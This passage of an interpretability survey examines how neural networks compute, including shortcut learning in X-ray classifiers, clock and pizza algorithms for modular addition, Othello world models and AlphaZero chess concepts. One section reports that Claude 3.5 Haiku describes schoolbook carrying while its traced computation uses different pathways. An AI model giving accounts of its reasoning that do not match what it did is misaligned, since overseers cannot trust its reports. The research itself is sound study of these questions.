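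The signal may also be present in networks built for other purposes. Banerjee and colleagues took a disease-detection network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the network's activations contained the information, but not that the network used it for its diagnoses. A network with random weights would also be a useful comparison here.

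### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Researchers were looking for race in the X-ray networks, but an engineer checking a diagnostic network may not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether explanations help in this situation. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

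When a flawed network was given an image containing the tag, attribution maps usually highlighted the tag. They were much worse at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. The maps could also highlight the tag at least as clearly when the network was not relying on it, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 with the flawed network and 0.76 with the sound one.

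A user who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at an image that has one, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. If a fifth of the images in a class contain the cue, as with the horses, someone who checks ten random maps from that class has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the cue. If only one in a hundred contains it, the chance is about 10%. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of flawed and sound networks on images without the cue and found no reliable sign of the flaw when the cue was the tag or the stripes.

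They also asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers from 1, "definitely" do not deploy, to 5, "definitely" deploy. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer, and TCAV, which scores how much an answer depends on concepts that people have chosen in advance.

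| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are median ratings. Without a warning, people who saw maps or TCAV scores rated the flawed network somewhat lower but did not reject it. Only those given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it, and TCAV needs someone to name the suspected concept first. Maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut nobody suspects, as they did with the blue margins around the aeroplanes. But Lapuschkin and colleagues found this shortcut by comparing maps across a whole class, and they still had to recognise what the unusual group had in common.

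### Changing the source and the cue

A hidden shortcut can look like a surprising ability until someone changes the conditions. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

The equivalent test for a network uses data from another source in which the suspected cue varies independently of the label. A new source alone is not enough. The race networks worked well at other hospitals, but they would have done so too if staff at all of those hospitals tended to use different settings for different groups of patients. Removing the cue is not enough either. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the network that had learned the watermark shortcut still had an AUC of 0.86 on pictures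 without watermarks, close to the 0.90 of a network that had never seen one. Its AUC fell to 0.79 only when watermarks were present but equally common on cats and dogs, because they then pushed some predictions toward the wrong label.

Researchers could compare X-rays of the same patients taken with different settings, or simulate the changes to avoid extra radiation. If the predicted race changed with the settings, the network would be using them. Researchers could also match the settings across racial groups and train a new network. A high AUC on matched images from several hospitals would be evidence of a signal that does not come from those settings, even if nobody could describe the signal.

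The result would apply only to the cues that the researchers varied. Accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as blurrier images at the new hospital, so the comparison should keep everything else as similar as possible. Some confounders are worth keeping. Clark and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a genetic disposition that causes both a disease's symptoms and a change visible on a scan. The change does not cause the disease, but a network that used it could work in any hospital because the link comes from the patients' biology, not from how the scans were taken.

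## Unfamiliar computations that were later worked out

Nobody has isolated the race signal in X-rays, but researchers have explained several other results that at first looked like noise or nonsense. These results came from a network that adds on a circle, a network that tracks a board game, the vision transformers with bright specks, and a version of Claude doing sums, though the explanation for Claude is less complete.

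### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p, as the hours do on a clock. With p = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1 instead of 8. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly learned to answer nearly all of the others too, a delay that researchers call *grokking*.

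In the trained network, one neuron's activity rose and fell in waves, with 42 cycles as an input number went from 0 to 112. Each increase of 1 moved the wave forward by 134 degrees, so neighbouring numbers produced very different activations. No everyday property of a number, such as being large or even, would fit this pattern. The network had clearly memorised its training pairs early on, so the neuron could have been part of a memorised table of answers, but it could also have been part of a general rule.

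Part of the oddity comes from the order in which people list numbers. If we list them as 0, 35, 70, 105, 27 and so on, adding 35 each time and subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches or passes it, the same neuron's activation forms a single smooth wave, because 35 × 42 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113.

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents this point by cos(wa) and sin(wa), then combines the points for a and b with two school identities:

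cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

A third identity turns these into a score for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/p turns, so p must divide k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, p cannot divide k and must divide a + b − c. The only candidate for which that holds is the remainder of a + b, which is the right answer. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the scores are:

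| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the right answer the top score, but the runners-up differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores widens the right answer's lead. This matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a slight error could put the wrong answer first. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

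The waves could not have come from the Fourier transform that the researchers used to find them. The transform loses no information, and a memorised table would normally need many more than five frequencies. But the presence of waves doesn't prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its error, or loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
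| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions for the five frequencies in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

There are ten directions because each of the five frequencies needs a cosine and a sine. Without them, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These results rule out a memorised table as the main source of the finished network's answers.

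The cleaned-up network did slightly better than the original, so the explanation does not describe the original exactly. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of their variation, and the remaining 5% seems to hurt performance slightly. Someone who wanted to predict the network's rare low-confidence outputs would need to explain that 5% too.

### The clock and the pizza

Finding a circle inside a network doesn't show how the network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply information from its two inputs, and the other gave both inputs a fixed, equal weight. Both learned to add and placed the numbers on circles.

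Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the *clock*. They found that the second network used another method, the *pizza*, which nobody had described before. It takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint depends only on the sum a + b, so the network can work out the answer from the slice in which the midpoint falls. Its score for c is

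|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes the scores weaker when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though the pairs have different sums, 8 and 10. For p = 59, the factor can fall to about 0.03. Several circles with different frequencies compensate for this, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be close together on another.

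Zhong and colleagues could use the formulas to tell the methods apart. The network's score for the right answer should depend on the difference a − b if it uses a pizza, but not if it uses a clock. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

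Without the pizza method for comparison, the clock formula's 75% would have looked like a respectable fit. Later work has questioned how different the two methods are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. They found nearly the same flat disc, the shape the pizza predicts, in the first layers of Zhong and colleagues' original clock and pizza networks. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention again produced almost indistinguishable first layers. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

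Their account starts from neurons whose input has the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are shifts. If the shifts are equal, another school identity turns this into

2cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

which already contains the pizza's factor. If they are independent, the group forms a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened version of it. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, learned the torus.

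One neuron of this kind gives little information about the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a large group of them produces it together. In the networks studied, each neuron's effect on candidate c is also a wave, cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the shift of its input, and the shifts are spread almost evenly around the circle. If we pass the input through a ReLU, multiply the output by this wave and sum over all shifts, everything cancels except a multiple of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the pizza formula. The paper describes this as majority voting among noisy neurons.

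They also explain why a network uses one set of frequencies and not another. Within each neuron, the frequencies compete during training, and which one dominates depends on the random starting weights. The rotation is part of the solution, but the number 42 has no special meaning and could differ in another training run.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes all of these networks as versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a network that adds modulo 66, the activation of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds to the remainder after division by 6. In a network that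 adds modulo 67, the activation repeats about every 6.09 numbers, which gives only an approximate remainder, but several approximate remainders can still identify one answer.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends on how detailed a description should be. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. This view is consistent with the measurements of Zhong and colleagues, since two networks can share a general procedure and still differ in which sums are hard for them.

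Even for this small task, some things remain unexplained. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all of the roughly p/2 frequencies, but adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found this change but do not know why it happens. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had tried every possible input to check what one layer of the pizza network computes, but had not explained how the layer computes it.

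### Mine and yours on an Othello board

The second puzzle came from probes of a network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers then removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

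Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time, slightly better than the 26.7% it achieved with an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

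Li and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence that the board was represented in the network, and not just worked out from the moves by the nonlinear probe. First, the probe's error on an untrained network was over 25%, so it could not work out the board by itself. Second, they edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's list of legal moves then contained an average of 0.12 errors for the edited board, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game can reach.

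This established that the network used a representation of the board, but the encoding still looked strange. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe to label discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg |
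|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that the new labels gave up to 99.5% accuracy and worked even for a single-layer network.

The wrong labels can make a simple code look complicated. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose the activations contain m and t as separate directions. A linear probe then computes um + vt + s, where u, v and s are fitted constants, and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. The results for (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must both be positive, and they add up to 2s, so s must be positive. The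 results for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must both be negative, and they also add up to 2s, so s must be negative. Since s can't be both, no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, but a nonlinear probe can do so by multiplying m by t.

The new labels, "mine" and "yours", also suit the game because one rule about enclosing the opponent's discs works for both players, without separate versions for black and white.

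Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. But more complicated nonlinear edits had worked about as well, so a successful edit was not enough to reveal the simpler code. The network's attention is better evidence. Some attention heads attended only to a player's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is hard to explain unless the network computes "mine" and "yours".

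To illustrate a lesson about "projecting our preconceptions", the researchers imagine a network in which one neuron holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable, and this may also be why some probes fail on chess concepts.

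The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than probes could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found weaknesses in the original evidence, so it tested the broader claim with different methods.

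### Specks that store information

The bright specks in the attention maps of vision transformers could have been noise, a flaw in the visualization method, or damage from training. They were surprising partly because DINO had clean maps and its more capable successor, DINOv2, did not. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found specks only in the three largest. In the largest, they appeared only after a third of the training and became distinct around layer 15 of 40. A flaw in the visualization method would probably have affected every size and every stage of training.

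The specks formed on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the network could discard local detail with little loss. Reconstructing the original pixels from a speck token gave an error of 25.2, against 18.4 for a normal token. This fits the earlier finding that speck tokens contain more information about the whole picture and less about their own position. The difference in whole-picture information was huge on aircraft, but on ImageNet a single speck token identified the class in 69.0% of cases and a normal token in 65.8%. The network's summary token reached 86.0%, so on ImageNet the specks were far from a complete record of the picture.

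In the decisive experiment, Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of network with and without registers, which are blank extra tokens where the network could store this information instead. One register was enough to remove the visible specks, though they settled on four. Classification accuracy stayed almost the same or rose slightly. With DINOv2, the score of LOST, a program that locates objects from a network's activations, rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the specks also disappeared but the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner activations are not always more useful, even for a program that depends on them.

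Retraining with registers shows that the specks are avoidable, but it can't show directly what they did in the original network, because the retrained network is a different one. The 2025 follow-up by Jiang and colleagues resolved most of this problem by moving the specks in already trained networks to a blank token that was not used in training, with no loss of accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues also point to similar outsized tokens in language models, where they attract so much attention that researchers call them "attention sinks". The behaviour is therefore not limited to pictures. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause it, and Baxevanakis and colleagues later found bright spots that the storage account doesn't explain. To compare networks, they treat the largest 2% of tokens in each one as outliers. Every network has a largest 2%, so this rule makes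 networks comparable but cannot by itself show that a network has specks.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Researchers can also ask a language model to explain how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Circuit tracing finds features inside the model and links them into pathways from the prompt to the answer.

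When asked how it adds two numbers such as 36 and 59, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But in the traced computation, one pathway approximates the sum while another works out its last digit. For instance, a feature active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5. A set of reading notes, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, compares such features to a memorised multiplication table.

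The two pathways are enough to find the sum without carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one possibility. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 92, the candidates would be 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. A table for the last digit needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The approximate remainders in modular addition work similarly, because each leaves several answers possible and only their combination determines the answer.

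The mismatch could mean that the model really carries the 1 and the tracing produced misleading fragments, or that the model's description is plausible but doesn't match its computation. The tracing supports the second explanation. That explanation also makes sense given how models are trained, because a model can learn from textbooks how people explain addition, while training on correct answers rewards any internal method that produces them.

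The account is incomplete because, as Anthropic says, its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Finding two pathways is good evidence that they exist, but ruling out a third, such as a memory of common sums or something like a carry, would take a much fuller account. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could replace most of the neurons with formulas and check the result on every possible pair, but a general language model has far more parts and uses them for far more things. The traced features also depend on the tool that extracts them, so the division into "rough size" and "last digit" may be neater than the computation itself. The finding concerns one small model from a generation that Anthropic has long since replaced.

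### How strange they turned out to be

None of these cases involves an alien concept. The Othello network is the most familiar, since it represents an ordinary board with labels that people had not thought to try. The clock is also a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form, because anyone who can read the time knows how to add on a circle. The pizza is less familiar, since nobody had described it as a way to add until Zhong and colleagues found it in a network, but it relies on ordinary geometry that people could learn.

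The specks have a familiar function, since computers have always needed somewhere to store intermediate results. Their contents are less clear. Probes show that they include information about the object's class, but a probe can only detect the properties it was trained to predict. The traced part of Claude's addition is also familiar, because it combines estimating a sum with checking its last digit, and people use both tricks. Whether the untraced part is familiar is unknown.

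These solved cases don't show that most strange results have familiar explanations. Solved puzzles make much better papers than unsolved ones, so failures are less likely to be published. More fundamentally, once people understand a computation well enough to explain it, they have an adequate concept for it, and it no longer counts as alien. A collection of solved cases could therefore never contain an alien concept, even if networks use many of them.

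The solved cases were also unusually easy to check. Researchers knew the rules of Othello and modular addition before they started, so they could calculate the right answer for any input. They had no such rules for the race signal in X-rays or the dense latents in language models.

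## Concepts from chess and Go programs stronger than people

The best chess and Go programs play far better than any person, so a strange idea of theirs may be a good one that people haven't learned yet. Such ideas are also easier to check than a pattern in an X-ray, because anyone can play on from a strange move and see who wins, even if they don't find the reasons for it convincing. For chess endings with few pieces, databases called tablebases list the result of perfect play.

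Ratings measure strength in the same impartial way. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. An advantage of 75 points gives 0.61.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, and a search uses these numbers to explore continuations. Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network.

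### From a preferred line of play to a vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that were unfamiliar to people. This is the work with four grandmasters that Hewitt and colleagues cite. A journal published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which its network's top move differed from that of an earlier version rated 75 points lower. This selection favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

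For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference and that a direction v in the activations represents it. They looked for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t.

Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the activations after t moves of a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v, and minimising it favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The inequality reverses for a plan that avoids something. The researchers added comparisons with lines that branch off later.

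A vector of zeros solves the problem as printed, so a working version needs another condition, such as a minimum gap of 1 between the two sides. Suppose the activations differ by (2, 1, 0) in one comparison and by (2, −1, 0.5) in another. The smallest vector that gives a gap of at least 1 in both is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the activation that is clearly higher along the preferred line in both comparisons.

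Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. One position supplies at most a few dozen comparisons, while layer 19, one of the two layers searched, has 16,384 activations. As long as no comparison is a combination of the others, some vector will satisfy them all, even in a network with random weights. Also, the researchers used only rejected lines that the search had rated clearly worse or explored clearly less, so a vector that represented only "a good position for this player" might satisfy the comparisons too. The evidence for the concepts therefore depends on the filters applied next.

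### Teaching a weaker network

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. For the student, they used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

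Students learned some of the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Comparison students, which learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, improved much less. But the students taught with prototypes also did better than the comparison students on random positions. Prototypes may therefore partly be good teaching material in general, as would be expected if some vectors represented something as broad as a good position. The advantage was larger on prototypes, so what the students learned was probably not entirely general.

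The second filter tested novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and derived a set of main directions from each group. A vector's novelty score is the error when it is reconstructed from the grandmasters' directions, minus the error when it is reconstructed from AlphaZero's. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the grandmasters' direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was above zero for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 that entered the first filter.

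The score compares AlphaZero's games with games people have played, which don't reflect everything people understand. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely meet an opponent who allows it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which could bias the comparison in favour of its directions. Finding vectors in human games by the same procedure would show how large this bias is.

### The four grandmasters

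Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all present or former world champions or close rivals for the title, took the same kind of test as the student networks. Each spent two hours on a set of puzzles, an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to them, and two more hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The published results do not identify the players:

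| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces. That trade is good for White with the pawn on h6 but loses otherwise. Another puzzle for the same concept called for a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance beside White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

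Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be immediately clear what these two puzzles have in common. They tried to describe each new concept by linking it to known concepts, such as having more space, that occur in the same positions. But their graph of these links contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is not very informative. The player could have learned either a real unit of chess knowledge that has no name or several loosely related tricks.

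The numbers are also small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If each of the ten that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. The journal version gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but thirteen whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32, but not if the changes varied somewhat more.

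Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group, which is a more serious problem. They studied only solutions to puzzles chosen for being hard and unusual, so they may just have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already look for such moves routinely. Their reply is plausible, but a control could have settled the question. Some players could have studied solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games, or everyone could have taken a second test on a concept they had not studied.

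The scoring also gave up part of the advantage that games offer. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, but they did not require that move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst of the drawing moves in practice, since the others ran no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. Some "wrong" answers may have been as good as AlphaZero's. Scores may also have understated what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Playing out the player's move and AlphaZero's move against a strong opponent would have shown whether the lessons improved the players' chess or only their ability to predict AlphaZero.

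Even a larger study of this design could not show how much of AlphaZero's chess is beyond people, because the first filter kept only what a network could learn from a modest number of examples, and the grandmasters saw only what was left. They would never have seen an idea that takes a million examples to learn or that no single direction represents. The 97.6% rejection rate does not estimate how common such ideas are, since the rejected vectors could include familiar concepts and vectors that fit only one position. It is also unclear why players did not improve on five of the concepts. These concepts may be too hard for people, four puzzles may be too few to teach them, or the vectors may not represent concepts at all.

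### Alien layers in a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make the bolder claim that the late layers of another program "think like aliens". The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Given a position and a possible move, it estimates a probability for the move. The researchers trained probes to recognise six strategic themes from its activations, including the knight outpost, where a pawn protects a knight deep in the opponent's half. The probes' accuracy was about 80% to 85% in the early layers but only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18.

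The fall in accuracy shows that these probes decode the themes less accurately in later layers, but it doesn't show what the network computes there. Linear probes also did badly on the Othello network until researchers changed the labels.

The high accuracy in early layers may not reflect human-like thinking either. The input includes the program's chosen move, and two of the three kinds of probe read the activations at that move's token. Several themes depend on the move, such as advancing a pawn on the a-, b- or c-file. If the chosen move is a pawn going from b2 to b4, the theme can be read almost directly from the input, and an early layer probably still contains that information. Later layers have to use the same token to evaluate the move, and may not need to keep a readable record of which pawn moved. Accuracy would then fall with depth even if the network evaluated moves exactly as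 a grandmaster does.

A probe trained on the board and the move alone, without the network, would test this. If it reached 85%, the early layers would have added nothing that the probes could detect, and the decline would mean only that the network stops storing its input in that form. If it reached 60%, the early layers must have computed something about the themes, and the later loss of that information would be more interesting. Probing a network with random weights would provide another useful baseline. Lomasov and colleagues report neither baseline, nor a control with shuffled labels.

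Their three kinds of probe also disagreed by a wide margin. These are the results for ordinary chess:

| Theme | Sparse vector | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a/b/c pawns | 83.3% | 77.0% | 63.4% |
| Advancing f/g/h pawns | 84.6% | 77.2% | 65.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 70.6% | 57.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 79.6% | 62.3% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 72.9% | 59.8% |
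| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 81.8% | 66.8% |

The neural probe is the most flexible and did worst on every theme. It receives the activations of all 79 tokens, including the one that the other probes use. It could nearly copy the logistic regression by giving the other 78 a weight of zero, so its low scores cannot mean that the information was missing. It had about twice as many parameters as the logistic regression, and the test suite has only about 100 positions for each theme, so it probably overfitted or got stuck on a poor solution. The sparse vector beat it by 18 to 21 points, a gap similar in size to the decline with depth, which was 15 to 30 points. A theme could therefore be present in layer 15 and still be hard for these probes to find with so little data. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which probes a different chess transformer for 172 concepts, uses up to 5,000 positions with each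 concept and 5,000 without it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings don't help. They had 40 expert-labelled positions for each theme. With 40 positions that show a theme and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. They describe a drop of 10% to 20% when probes trained on ordinary chess classified Chess960 positions. In their table, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Accuracy fell for all six themes and all three probes, so the drop is probably real. It doesn't necessarily mean that the network had only memorised patterns, because a probe fitted to ordinary positions may do worse on unusual ones even if it reads the board directly. This is another reason to run the board-only baseline.

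Human concepts do not generally fade with depth in AlphaZero. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work in which the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) was clearest in the middle to late layers. Schut and colleagues tested their method on themes from the same test suite that Lomasov and colleagues used. In four late layers, the vectors satisfied 90% to 92% of held-out comparisons between better and worse lines of play. These percentages are not directly comparable with the probe accuracies, but they make it less likely that a network must lose human themes in its last layers to play well.

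### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go players have learned from moves that once seemed bizarre. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot recalls AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol and cites a study by Shin and others, which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs had improved human play. But such programs can also make strange moves that are bad.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own side of the games. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply.

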